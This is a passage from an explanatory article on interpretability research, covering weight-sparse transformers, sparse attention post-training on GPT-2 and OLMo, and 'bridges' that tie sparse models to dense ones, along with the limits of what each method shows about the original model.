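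These results are stronger evidence against the pruning algorithm than against sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns more generally that conclusions about circuits depend on how the circuits are extracted and compared.

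### What another model can show about the original

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, separates methods that analyse a finished model from methods that make a model interpretable by design. The SAEs of Braun and Farnik belong to the first group. They don't change the model's weights, so intervening on one of their features tests the model one wants to understand. A circuit found in a weight-sparse model describes only that model. A dense model with the same prediction loss may work quite differently. The dense model's failure on long lists suggests a similar mechanism, but it could have other causes.

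Sparse attention training falls between the two, because it starts from the original model and then changes it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every attention connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen limit:

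| Model | Loss before | Loss limit | Attention connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, with 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

This leaves each attention head in GPT-2 with far fewer than one connection per token. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Attribution graphs also became easier to read, because fewer heads carried each edge. The purpose is to leave fewer connections to trace, which does not require the remaining attention weights to identify the words that decided the output.

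Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the attention in the original models is redundant. The small rise in loss supports this, because it means a model can predict nearly as well with far fewer connections. But it doesn't show that the original model relies on those same connections. In a toy task of adding two-digit numbers, the ordinary model spread information about each digit over all the tokens, while the sparse model used a compact circuit. That circuit is easier to explain, but it isn't how the ordinary model added the numbers.

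Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to a particular dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges". At each layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back, much like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations. The training also requires that a mixture of layers from both models, joined by bridges, make the same predictions as the dense model.

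They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked cases in a model with four layers, but they test the original model directly. The first case supports the claim that both models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways at that point. To show that the dense model also computes it the same way, one would have to change the earlier steps of the sparse circuit too and check that each change has the predicted effect in the dense model.
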